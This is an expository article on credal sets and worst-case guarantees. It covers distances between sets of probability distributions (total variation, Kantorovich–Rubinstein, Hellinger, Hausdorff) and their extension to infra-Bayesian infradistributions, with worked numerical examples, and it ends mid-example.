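# Distances between sets of probability distributions, and whether worst-case guarantees survive small errors in the set

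## What does a worst-case guarantee over a set of distributions promise?

In decision theory and statistics, a credal set is a set of probability distributions over the same outcomes, which an agent uses when it cannot justify choosing any single distribution. The agent computes each action's expected utility under every distribution in the set, then takes the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. This guarantees only that the action's average utility will be at least that lowest value if the distribution that really produces the outcomes is in the set.

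But an agent seldom has exactly the right set, because it learns the set from data or a person writes it down. The guarantee is therefore useful only if a small error in the set causes a small change in the guarantee, and "small" must be defined for both the error and the change.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define a credal set as a nonempty closed convex set of distributions. Closed means that the set contains its own limits: if distributions in the set approach some distribution, that one is in the set as well. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. If two distributions belong to it, so does the one that results from tossing a coin, of whatever bias, to decide which of the two to draw from. The *lower expectation* of a function f over a credal set C is the smallest expected value that f has under any member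 of C:

E_C[f] = min { E_P[f] : P in C }

The *worst-case guarantee* of an action is the lower expectation of utility under that action, and the *maximin choice* is the action with the highest guarantee. The same definitions apply to a policy, which is a plan for what to do after each possible history. Since different actions can have different consequences, the agent needs a credal set for each action. Kosoy and Pathak use the term *hypothesis* for a rule that assigns a credal set to each action.

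One small example covers most of what follows. An action succeeds with probability p, and all that is certain is that p lies in [0.3, 0.6]. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the expected utility is p and the guarantee is 0.3. A second action gives 0.32 whatever happens, so it is the maximin choice. If the agent has instead learned the interval [0.35, 0.7], it calculates a guarantee of 0.35 for the first action and prefers it to the certain 0.32. If p is in fact 0.3, the agent gets 0.3 on average, which is 0.05 less than the guarantee it calculated and 0.02 less than the second action would have given.

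The guarantee concerns averages, so a single attempt may fail even when the set is correct. It holds even in a hostile environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lets nature pick a new distribution from the set on every round, based on everything that has happened so far. Over 1,000 attempts at the first action, nature may vary p within [0.3, 0.6], and the expected number of successes is still at least 300. If nature is indifferent, the agent may do much better.

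### Why use a set

One reason is that the evidence may not single out a distribution. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. As the philosopher Henry Kyburg pointed out, anyone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 and treats the tosses as independent must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads. Someone who has no idea of the bias has no grounds for that confidence. Using the set of all possible biases instead does not require it.

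Halpern's other example is a bag of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win a dollar on red than on blue, and most would also rather win it on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires it to be less likely. Lower expectations fit both. If the probability of blue can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7, the guaranteed expected winnings are $0.30 on red, $0 on blue, $0.70 on "blue or yellow", and $0.30 on "red or yellow".

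People dispute how much this pattern of choice proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than its reputation suggests. It also cites a rival explanation, that people may suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage over them. But the argument from the coin depends on whether the agent has grounds for a precise number, not on what people choose in a laboratory, and often the agent has no such grounds.

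The second reason applies to agents that learn. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of candidate environments and a probability for each, and the standard theorems about its success assume that the true environment is on the list. Appel and Kosoy consider this unrealistic for anything that acts in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would be far more complex than the agent itself. In their example of a household robot, fixed probability distributions describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. They describe the people around it less well, and those people may also change their behaviour in response to the robot. A credal set can reflect this difference by including a wider range of distributions for the people than for the objects.

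A learner can keep making bad predictions indefinitely if its list of hypotheses omits the truth. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, imagines an agent that believes it is watching independent tosses of a coin with a fixed unknown bias. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven tosses the agent has seen five heads. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of heads and two to the count of tosses, gives a probability of 6/9 for another head, just before eight tails in a row. At the end of every later run, the agent again favors the side that has just come up, and it takes longer each time to recover.

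Gelb also gives a case where using a set of distributions keeps an agent from making a losing bet. There are two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and a powerful predictor, Omega, chooses which one to ask. The agent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or it may decline. A Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice is unrelated to whether the agent's answer is right expects an average profit of five cents, so it bets. But Omega asks a question the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so it loses 47.5 cents per round on average. A second agent has the same beliefs about the answers but allows for every possible way Omega might choose the question. Whatever it plans to bet, it loses on average under some distribution in its set. Declining is worth zero under all of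 them, so it declines.

A very wide set gives a very weak guarantee. Over the set of all distributions, an action's guarantee is the utility of its worst outcome. The agent therefore benefits from narrowing the set as long as it still contains the true distribution, which is why errors at the edge of the set matter.

### Sets and lower expectations carry the same information

Requiring the sets to be closed and convex doesn't restrict the guarantees they can give. A set gives the same guarantees as its convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains it), because the expected utility under a mixture of two distributions is an average of the two expected utilities, and an average is never below the smaller of the two. An agent that allows only p = 0.3 and p = 0.6 therefore has the same guarantee, for every action and every utility, as one that allows the whole interval between them. Adding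 a set's limit points doesn't change its guarantees either.

Halpern states the converse as a theorem for finitely many outcomes. If two sets have the same lower expectation for every function, then the smallest closed convex sets containing them are identical. Suppose a distribution Q lies outside a closed convex set C. Then a flat surface separates Q from C, and this surface corresponds to a function f whose expected value is lower under Q than under any member of C. Adding Q to C would lower the guarantee for f. Closed convex sets and lower expectations thus correspond one to one, so an agent can store whichever is more convenient.

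For this, the agent needs the lower expectations of all functions, including those that combine gains with losses, and not just the lowest probabilities of events. In the first of two sets Halpern describes, blue and yellow each have probability at most 0.5. In the second, blue and yellow are equally likely, whatever that probability is. Every event has the same lowest probability over both sets, but a bet that pays 1 on blue and loses 1 on yellow has a lower expectation of −0.5 over the first set and 0 over the second. (Halpern prints −1 for the first set, but the cap on yellow rules that out.)

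### Two traditions

The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them in a 1991 book, where he calls lower expectations "lower previsions". Economists reached the same mathematics by studying choice. Abraham Wald had considered worst-case expected utility by 1950, and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, showed which preferences it describes. Their distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion, which says that someone indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In the marble bag, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a guarantee of 0, but a fair coin toss between the two wins with probability 0.35 whatever the bag contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent who satisfies this and a few more familiar axioms acts as if it maximised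 the minimum expected utility over a closed convex set, and that its preferences determine the set uniquely unless it is indifferent among all acts. As Halpern says, it is debatable whether the axioms are requirements of rationality. A newer tradition is infra-Bayesianism, which Alexander Appel, under the name Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy launched in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They wanted a theory for learning agents whose hypotheses are incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might state only that every other bit of a sequence is 0 and leave the remaining bits open. The agent can hope to learn this pattern and benefit from it, however complicated the rest of the sequence is. Appel and Kosoy also found that plain sets of distributions do not carry enough information for consistent updating on evidence, so they moved to infradistributions, which are more general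 and include credal sets as a special case.

### Distances between two single distributions

Any distance between sets of distributions starts from a distance between single distributions. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten of these and gives examples in which the speed of convergence depends on the metric. Three distances between single distributions matter here.

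The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If a trial either succeeds or fails, and the probability of success is 0.3 under one distribution and 0.35 under the other, the distance is 0.05. Total variation distance ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If one distribution puts all its probability on 0.9 and the other puts it all on 1, the distance is 1, the maximum, and it would still be 1 if the first number were 0.9999.

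The *Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance*, or KR distance, does take account of it, through Lipschitz functions. A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant (*On a Schur-like property for spaces of measures*, 2017). On a line, a 1-Lipschitz function never climbs or falls more steeply than 45 degrees. The KR distance between P and Q is the largest difference between E_P[f] and E_Q[f] over all 1-Lipschitz functions f with values in [−1, 1]. For the two distributions concentrated on 0.9 and on 1, it is 0.1, because such a function can change by at most 0.1 between the two points.

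The KR distance has several names. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, call it the flat norm and mention Kantorovich–Rubinstein as an alternative, while *Comparison of viscosity solutions for a class of non-linear PDEs* (2026) calls it the bounded Lipschitz distance. The better-known Wasserstein-1 distance drops the bound on the values of f. If one distribution is certain to give 0 and another is certain to give 10, the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is 10 and the KR distance is 2.

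*Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of probabilities. When there are finitely many outcomes,

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² )

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. Between success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.35 it is about 0.038. The square roots magnify differences between very small probabilities, so that 0 and 0.01 are about 0.071 apart, almost twice as far. That fits what an observer could learn from data, since a single success refutes the claim that success is impossible, whereas telling 0.3 from 0.35 takes hundreds of trials. Appel and Kosoy use Hellinger distance in their regret bounds for this kind of reason: a learner has trouble separating hypotheses that are close in it.

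| Two distributions | Total variation | KR | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability 0.3 and 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.038 |
| Success probability 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.071 |
| Certainty of 0.9 and certainty of 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

For the KR figures in the first two rows, the distance between success and failure is 1. Total variation and Hellinger distance can differ a good deal in size, but they always go to zero together, because the square of the Hellinger distance is at most the total variation distance, which is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance. As in the last row, two distributions can be as far apart as possible in total variation but close in KR distance.

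The usual distance between whole sets is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the other set. In the running example, the lower ends of the two intervals are 0.05 apart and the upper ends 0.1. The first action's guarantee was off by 0.05, which was enough to change what the agent did. That example has only two outcomes and one unknown number. Learning agents use sets of distributions over long histories and update those sets as evidence comes in, and their utilities may jump between neighbouring outcomes. If the learned set is close to the true one, is the guarantee close too?

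## How far apart are two credal sets?

The Hausdorff distance between two credal sets depends on the points in each set that are farthest from the other set. The gap between their nearest points would be useless as a measure because it can be zero even when the difference between the sets changes the agent's decision. The true interval [0.3, 0.6] and the learned interval [0.35, 0.7] overlap, so the gap is zero, but the agent with the learned interval picks the wrong action.

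### One-sided distances

Start from any distance d between single distributions, such as total variation. The distance from a distribution P to a credal set B is the distance from P to the nearest member of B. The *one-sided distance* from A to B is the largest value this takes as P ranges over A:

d(A → B) = max over P in A of [ min over Q in B of d(P, Q) ]

The *Hausdorff distance* between A and B is the larger of d(A → B) and d(B → A).

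In the running example, total variation distance is the difference in success probability. The true point farthest from the learned interval is 0.3, and the nearest learned point to it is 0.35, so the one-sided distance from the true set to the learned set is 0.05. In the other direction, the farthest learned point is 0.7, and the nearest true point to it is 0.6, so the one-sided distance is 0.1. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two, 0.1.

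The one-sided distance from one set to another is zero when the first lies inside the second. If the agent had learned [0.2, 0.8], the distance from the true set to the learned set would be 0 and the distance back would be 0.2. If it had learned [0.4, 0.5], these distances would be 0.1 and 0. An agent with the wide interval calculates a guarantee of 0.2 for an action that really guarantees 0.3, while an agent with the narrow one calculates 0.4 and may get less. The Hausdorff distance alone doesn't show which of these mistakes an agent has made.

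With more than two outcomes, convexity reduces the number of points to check. If B is convex, the distance from a mixture of two distributions to B is at most the corresponding weighted average of their distances to B. The largest distance therefore occurs at a corner of A, if A has corners. Suppose the agent believes that 35 of the 100 marbles in Halpern's bag are red, when the true number is 30. The true credal set is a line segment from "30 red, 70 blue" to "30 red, 70 yellow". The nearest distribution to the first end in the agent's set is "35 red, 65 blue", at a total variation distance of 0.05. The other end is also 0.05 from the agent's set, and both ends of the agent's segment are 0.05 from the true set, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.05.

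### The distance equals the largest error in any guarantee

The Hausdorff distance is defined by how far apart the distributions in two credal sets are, but it also measures how much the sets' guarantees can differ, which is what the agent cares about. *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* (Cattaneo, 2014) proves that the Hausdorff distance between A and B equals the largest difference between the lower expectations E_A[f] and E_B[f] over all functions f with values in [−1, 1]. The paper proves this as a step towards studying whether updating on evidence is continuous.

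Cattaneo measures the distance between single distributions by the largest difference in expected value over functions with values in [−1, 1], which is twice the total variation distance. On that scale the two intervals of the running example are 0.2 apart. The function that equals 1 if the action fails and −1 if it succeeds shows this, since its lower expectation is −0.2 over the true interval and −0.4 over the learned one. Škulj and Hable (2011), in *Coefficients of ergodicity for Markov chains with uncertain parameters*, had already proved the identity for finitely many outcomes, using functions with values in [0, 1]. Their version gives the total variation distance itself, so the intervals are again 0.1 apart.

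The proof is short. Let F be the set of functions with values in [−1, 1], and write the distance between two distributions as

d(P, Q) = max over f in F of ( E_Q[f] − E_P[f] )

There is no need for an absolute value, because F contains −f whenever it contains f. Now fix a distribution P in A. Its distance to B is

min over Q in B of [ max over f in F of ( E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ) ]

One can read this as a game. A tester chooses f to make the difference large, and an opponent chooses Q from B to make it small. Here the opponent moves first, and the tester sees Q before choosing f. In most games it is an advantage to move second, so the tester might do worse if the order were the other way round. The minimax theorem rules this out under certain conditions. The difference must be linear in Q and in f, both players must choose from convex sets, and B must be compact, which every closed set of distributions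 over finitely many outcomes is. The distance from P to B is therefore also

max over f in F of [ min over Q in B of ( E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ) ]

For a fixed f, the smallest value of E_Q[f] over B is by definition the lower expectation E_B[f], so this is the largest value of E_B[f] − E_P[f]. It remains to find the worst-placed P in A. For each f, the difference is largest when E_P[f] is smallest, and the smallest value of E_P[f] over A is E_A[f]. Hence

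d(A → B) = max over f in F of ( E_B[f] − E_A[f] )

Exchanging A and B gives the other one-sided distance, and the larger of the two is the largest absolute difference between E_A[f] and E_B[f].

Cattaneo's proof allows infinitely many outcomes. It includes probabilities that obey the addition rule for finitely many events but may not obey it for infinite sequences of events. This wider class has the compactness that the minimax theorem requires.

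By the last formula, if A is the true set and B the learned set, d(A → B) is the most by which the learned set overstates any guarantee, and d(B → A) is the most by which it understates one. For functions with values in [0, 1], the learned interval overstates guarantees by at most 0.05, and the first action reaches this maximum. It understates them by at most 0.1, as it does for an action that yields 1 on failure, where the true guarantee is 0.4 but the agent calculates 0.3.

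Any positive distance can change a decision. Yanç (2026) points out in *The Price of Relearning* that if two credal sets give a risky action different guarantees, a safe payment between those guarantees makes one agent prefer the risk and the other prefer safety. The certain 0.32 did this in the running example. Yanç's example uses two intervals for the probability of a state, about [0.632, 0.903] and [0.7, 0.9]. One comes from revising every member of an older set, and the other from building a new set around the revised estimate. The Hausdorff distance between them is about 0.068. A bet that wins 1 if the state holds and loses 1 otherwise has a guarantee of 0.263 over the first interval and 0.4 over the second. The difference of 0.137 is twice the Hausdorff distance, the maximum possible for a bet with payoffs between −1 and 1. An agent using the first interval would therefore take a certain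 0.3 over the bet, while an agent using the second would take the bet.

### Why the sets must be convex

The minimax step fails if B is not convex. Suppose B contains only the success probabilities 0.3 and 0.6, and P is 0.45. If the opponent moves first, the tester can answer 0.6 with a function that is larger on success, or 0.3 with one that is larger on failure, and either way the difference is 0.15, the total variation distance. If the tester moves first, the opponent answers a function that is larger on success with 0.3 and one that is larger on failure with 0.6, so the tester can do no better than a constant function, which gives a difference of zero. If B were convex, it would also contain 0.45, the even mixture of 0.3 and 0.6. The opponent could then play P itself, and the difference would be zero in either order.

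The two-point set and the full interval [0.3, 0.6] are thus 0.15 apart in Hausdorff distance, although they give the same guarantee for every action. The mismatch can be far larger with more outcomes. With 100 outcomes, the set of 100 distributions that are each certain of one outcome has the set of all distributions as its convex hull, so the two sets give the same guarantees. But the uniform distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.99 from each of those 100 distributions, so the Hausdorff distance between the sets is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1.

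The remedy is to take convex hulls before measuring. Yanç states that, for any two compact sets of distributions over finitely many states, the largest difference in guarantees equals the Hausdorff distance between their closed convex hulls. If an agent stored a finite list of candidate distributions and compared the bare list with the true set, it would count the gaps between candidates as errors, even though those gaps affect no guarantee. The comparison could overstate the difference in guarantees but never understate it, because taking hulls never increases the Hausdorff distance.

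### Replacing a set by a simpler one

The identity concerns the largest difference over all functions at once. Kroupa (2009) proved in *Affinity and Continuity of Credal Set Operator* that, when there are finitely many outcomes, convergence for each function separately is enough. If the guarantees from a sequence of credal sets approach those from a credal set C for every function, the sets converge to C in Hausdorff distance. In this case, the map from lower expectations to credal sets is a *homeomorphism*, meaning that it is one-to-one and continuous in both directions.

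This works because changing f by at most 0.01 at every outcome changes its lower expectation by at most 0.01. A finite grid of functions can therefore stand in for all of them. If every function is within 0.01 of one on the grid, and the lower expectations of two sets differ by at most 0.01 on the grid, they differ by at most 0.03 on any function. But this is impractical as a test, because covering the functions with values in [−1, 1] this finely takes 100 values for each outcome, which means a million functions for three outcomes and 10²⁰ for ten.

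Škulj and Hable add that the space of lower expectations is complete, so if the credal sets in a sequence become arbitrarily close to one another, they converge to a credal set. If each set lies inside the one before, the limit is the intersection of them all. For example, if a learner's intervals shrink from [0.2, 0.7] towards [0.3, 0.6], its guarantee for the first action rises towards 0.3.

Kroupa uses the homeomorphism to justify replacing complicated credal sets with polytopes, which are the convex hulls of finitely many points. Polytopes are easier to work with because a lower expectation over one is the smallest of finitely many averages, one for each corner. Kroupa shows that any credal set over finitely many outcomes is a limit of *simple* polytopes, in which every corner belongs to the same number of faces. A cube is simple, but a square pyramid isn't, because four faces meet at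 its top and three at each corner of its base. As the polytopes converge to the credal set, their guarantees converge to the guarantees of that set.

To see how quickly polytopes can approximate a set, take three outcomes and the disc of all distributions within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from the uniform one. A regular polygon with 12 corners on the disc's edge is at a Euclidean Hausdorff distance of 0.0034 from the disc, and one with 24 corners is at 0.0009, so doubling the corners divides the error by about four. Because the polygon lies inside the disc, it can only overstate guarantees, so a cautious agent would draw the polygon around the disc instead. The proof of Kroupa's theorem shows that the polytopes exist but gives no general procedure for finding them. The theorem also leaves infinite outcome spaces open, because it is harder to define convergence for sets of distributions there.

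### When some outcomes are close together

Like total variation, a Hausdorff distance based on it ignores how close outcomes are. Let A contain all distributions over outcomes from 0 to 0.9, and B all distributions over outcomes from 0 to 1. B includes the distribution that puts all its probability on 1, and every member of A gives that outcome zero probability, so the Hausdorff distance based on total variation is 1, the maximum. The Hausdorff distance based on the KR distance is only 0.1, because moving probability a distance of at most 0.1 is enough to turn any member of B into a member of A.

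In *Generalized Wasserstein distance and weak convergence of sublinear expectations*, Li and Lin (2015) applied this construction to Wasserstein distances. For Wasserstein-1, they proved the matching identity that the Hausdorff distance equals the largest difference in guarantees over 1-Lipschitz functions. (They state it for the highest expected values, but replacing f with −f gives the result for the lowest.) Their proof has the same structure as Cattaneo's and also relies mainly on a minimax theorem. The sets must be convex and weakly compact, where weak convergence means that the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges.

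Li and Lin also need the contribution of remote outcomes to the expected distance from a fixed point to vanish uniformly across the set. Without such a condition, distributions can assign nearly the same probabilities while their means stay apart. Suppose the nth distribution gives probability 1/n to the outcome n and the remaining probability to 0. As n grows, the probability of 0 approaches 1, but the mean is always 1, and so is the Wasserstein-1 distance from the distribution that always gives 0. The KR distance between the same two distributions is at most 2/n, because the functions in its definition stay between −1 and 1. Because these functions are bounded, the identity carries over to the KR distance without the condition on remote outcomes.

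On the real line, Alonso de la Fuente and Terán (2023), in *Sets of Probability Measures and Convex Combination Spaces*, recognised Li and Lin's Wasserstein-1 construction as the ordinary Hausdorff metric on compact sets of distributions, and they dropped the requirement of convexity. The distance is still a metric without convexity, but it can then exceed the largest difference in guarantees. They use it to prove a law of large numbers for sets. Suppose that an agent makes 100 independent attempts at the first action, each with a success probability somewhere in [0.3, 0.6]. For any such probabilities, the distribution of the success rate is within a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.05 of the point mass at their average, and within 0.005 for 10,000 attempts. As the number of attempts grows, the set of possible distributions of the success rate therefore approaches the set of point masses between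 0.3 and 0.6. It does not do so in total variation. If every attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, the chance that exactly half of 100 attempts succeed is 8%, so the total variation distance to the point mass at 0.5 is 0.92, and it grows with more attempts.

The distance also depends on whether the sets describe hidden states or what the agent observes. Suppose two sets give the intervals [0.3, 0.6] and [0.35, 0.7] for the probability of a hidden state, and the agent sees only a signal that is right 80% of the time. The intervals for the probability of a positive signal are then [0.38, 0.56] and [0.41, 0.62], and the Hausdorff distance falls from 0.1 to 0.06. Yanç proves that passing from states to observations never increases the distance. The distance can even fall to zero, for instance if the signal is positive half the time in either state. In that case the agent's guarantees for bets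 on the signal are exact, even though its guarantees for bets on the state are as wrong as before.

### The maximal distance between members

Škulj and Hable also discuss the largest distance between a member of one set and a member of the other. For the running example it is 0.4, the distance from 0.3 in the true interval to 0.7 in the learned one. This maximal distance can be positive even between a set and itself. For [0.3, 0.6] it is 0.3, the width of the interval.

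| Learned set, when the true set is [0.3, 0.6] | True to learned | Learned to true | Hausdorff | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.35, 0.7] | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| [0.2, 0.8] | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| [0.4, 0.5] | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| [0.3, 0.6] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The maximal distance thus combines the difference between two sets with their imprecision. It is at most the Hausdorff distance plus the width of either set, and it reaches that limit in the first row, where 0.4 = 0.1 + 0.3. It is a reasonable measure of how much two distributions can disagree when one is taken from each set. It is also easier to compute than the Hausdorff distance, because it is determined by each event's highest and lowest probabilities in the two sets. These do not determine the Hausdorff distance, since different credal sets can agree on all of them.

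*Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (Škulj, 2018) uses a set's maximal distance from itself to measure its imprecision. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) uses half that distance to measure how much a classifier doesn't know, which gives 0.15 for [0.3, 0.6]. The paper tests this measure by letting classifiers abstain on the inputs where it was largest. On 59 data sets with at most ten classes, the average score for accuracy across abstention rates was 86.8 out of 100. An older measure scored 87.1 but took about 8.7 seconds to compute, compared with 0.004 seconds for the new one.

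The maximal distance would be a poor target for learning. In the table, the overconfident interval [0.4, 0.5] has a smaller maximal distance from the true set than the true set has from itself. A learner that minimised this distance would settle on the single success probability 0.45, which is at maximal distance 0.15 from the true set, and would calculate a guarantee of 0.45 for an action that guarantees only 0.3.

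## How is the distance extended to infradistributions?

The Hausdorff distance compares two credal sets, but after an infra-Bayesian agent updates on evidence, it usually holds an infradistribution that no credal set can represent. Comparing its beliefs with the ones it should hold therefore requires a distance between infradistributions.

### What a credal set leaves out

Appel and Kosoy, writing under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa, illustrate the problem with two possible environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. In COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for which environment it is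 in.

Before the toss, always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its guarantee is 0.5. Saying what the coin shows is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its guarantee is 0.25. Of the four plans that don't randomise, always saying "tails" has the highest guarantee.

Now suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent updates each environment separately and forgets everything else. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers guarantee 0, so the agent no longer cares whether it follows its plan, even though abandoning the plan would have halved the guarantee it calculated before the toss. An update rule is *dynamically consistent* if, after seeing the evidence, an agent that follows the rule still prefers what it would have planned to do in that case.

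The agent forgot the reward it would have had if the coin had shown tails. Under its plan, that possibility contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent adds these amounts back and multiplies the rewards after heads by their probability of one half, "tails" is again worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while "heads" is worth 1 and 0.25, so the agent sticks to its plan.

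Updating each distribution separately also discards how well each one predicted the evidence. Suppose the evidence had probability 0.3 under a distribution that then leads to outcome 0, and probability 0.1 under another that then leads to outcome 1. The agent gets nothing if the evidence doesn't occur. If it does occur, the agent has 50 cents and may bet on either outcome at even odds. An agent that keeps only the updated distributions won't bet, since any bet leaves it with less than 50 cents in one of the outcomes. But judged from before the evidence, not betting guarantees an average of only 5 cents, which is 0.1 times 50. Betting 25 cents on outcome 1 guarantees an average of 7.5 cents, which is 0.3 times 25 under the first distribution and 0.1 times 75 under the second.

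### From a-measures to infradistributions

An *a-measure* keeps both pieces of information in a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a nonnegative number. A measure gives each outcome a weight, as a probability distribution does, but the weights needn't add up to 1. The a-measure assigns a function f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum (or integral) of f weighted by m. After an update, the total weight of m reflects how probable the evidence was, and b holds the expected utility from the cases the evidence ruled out.

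In the coin example, two outcomes remain possible after the coin shows heads: either the answer "heads" pays or the answer "tails" pays. Let f(H) and f(T) be what the agent's chosen answer earns in each. COPY becomes the a-measure with weight 0.5 on H and b = 0.5. REVERSE HEADS becomes the one with weight 0.5 on T and b = 0.25. The worst-case value of f is thus the smaller of 0.5 f(H) + 0.5 and 0.5 f(T) + 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from both and doubling the results doesn't change which answer is better, and it gives

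h(f) = min { f(H) + 0.5, f(T) }

The answer "heads" has f(H) = 1 and f(T) = 0, so h(f) = 0. The answer "tails" has f(H) = 0 and f(T) = 1, so h(f) = 0.5. The subtraction and doubling ensured that h maps the constant function 0 to 0 and the constant function 1 to 1. Every infradistribution has this normalisation.

Several sets of a-measures can produce the same h. As with credal sets, adding mixtures and limit points doesn't change h. Adding a copy of one of the set's a-measures with a larger b doesn't change h either, because the copy gives every function a higher value than the original does and so never gives the minimum. *Upper completion* adds all such copies, which leaves one standard set for each h.

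In the example, this set can be drawn with the weight on H, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. The remaining weight is on T. The two original a-measures are the points (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). Their mixtures form the line segment between them, and upper completion adds everything above it. For comparison, the credal set of all distributions over H and T becomes everything on or above the horizontal axis. Its lower expectation is min { f(H), f(T) }, which is 0 for both answers.

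In general, an infradistribution is a closed, convex and upper-complete set of a-measures that satisfies the normalisation and whose measures all lie in some compact set. This last condition limits the measures' total weight and keeps that weight from shifting to ever more remote outcomes. The set of all distributions over the whole numbers fails the condition because its members can put all their weight on arbitrarily large numbers. When the outcome space is itself compact, only the limit on total weight matters.

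The set H and the functional h determine each other:

h(f) = min { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }

H = { (m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every bounded continuous f }

The functionals h that arise in this way are concave, monotone and normalised. They also have a finite Lipschitz constant, and the values of a function f on a compact set of outcomes almost determine h(f). This correspondence between sets and functionals is an instance of Legendre–Fenchel duality and extends the one between credal sets and lower expectations.

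The second formula gives the line in the drawing. If m gives weight p to H and 1 − p to T, then b must be at least h(f) − p f(H) − (1 − p) f(T) for every f. This expression is largest when f(T) = f(H) + 0.5, and its value there is p/2, so the boundary rises from 0 to 0.5 as p goes from 0 to 1.

An infradistribution is crisp if it comes from a credal set alone. The a-measures that matter then have total weight 1 and b = 0, and h satisfies h(c + af) = c + a h(f) for every constant c and every a ≥ 0. The functional in the coin example isn't crisp, because it assigns the answer "tails" a value of 0.5, and that value stays at 0.5 when both possible payoffs of the answer double.

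### The infra-KR metric

Appel and Kosoy define the distance between two infradistributions as

d(h, h′) = sup |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖)

Here f ranges over all bounded Lipschitz functions, Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f, and ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of f. The supremum is the largest value of the ratio or, if no function attains a largest value, the limit the ratio approaches.

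For two single distributions P and Q, this distance is the KR distance. Let F be the set of 1-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1, 1]. Dividing any bounded Lipschitz f by max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖) gives a member of F. Since expectations are linear, the difference between E_P[f] and E_Q[f] is divided by the same number. So the ratio for f is the difference in expectation for some member of F, and the largest such difference is the KR distance.

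In the coin example, if the outcomes H and T are a distance of 1 apart, then h is a distance of 0.5 from the lower expectation over all distributions. For the function with f(H) = 0 and f(T) = 0.5, h gives 0.5 and the lower expectation gives 0, and no function produces a larger difference. The value 0.5 is also the b of the a-measure that puts all its weight on H.

The distance is a metric. It is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality because the difference between h(f) and h′(f) does so for each f. If the distance is zero, then h and h′ agree on all bounded Lipschitz functions. These functions approximate any bounded continuous function closely enough on compact sets that h and h′ agree on it too.

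Dropping Lip(f) and the 1 from the denominator leaves

sup |h(f) − h′(f)| / ‖f‖

over all bounded continuous f, which is the analogue of total variation distance, on the doubled scale that Cattaneo uses. It is a very demanding standard for agents that predict long histories. Suppose two environments produce identical observations for 1,000 steps, after which one produces only zeros and the other only ones. If the distance between two histories is 2 to the power −n when they first differ at step n, then the KR distance between the environments is less than 2 to the power −1,000. Their total variation distance is 1. In KR distance, a learner can get close to the truth by being right for longer and longer, whereas in total variation it has to be right about the whole infinite future.

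The 1 in the denominator makes no difference for single distributions, but it does once b can be positive. Replace the 0.5 in the coin example with 0.01, so that h(f) = min { f(H) + 0.01, f(T) }. Then h never differs from the lower expectation over all distributions by more than 0.01, and the infra-KR distance between them is 0.01. But if f(H) = −0.005 and f(T) = 0.005, the two values differ by 0.01 while ‖f‖ is only 0.005. The analogue of total variation is therefore at least 2, which is its maximum for two single distributions. The same happens for any positive bonus, however small, because f can be scaled down with it. The 1 prevents this by keeping the denominator from shrinking to zero as f does.

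The definition also needs functions outside F, for which one outcome is enough to show the reason. A function is then just a number c, and the only probability distribution gives it the value c. Add to this distribution the a-measure with weight ½ and some b of at least ½. The resulting infradistribution is

h_b(c) = min { c, c/2 + b }

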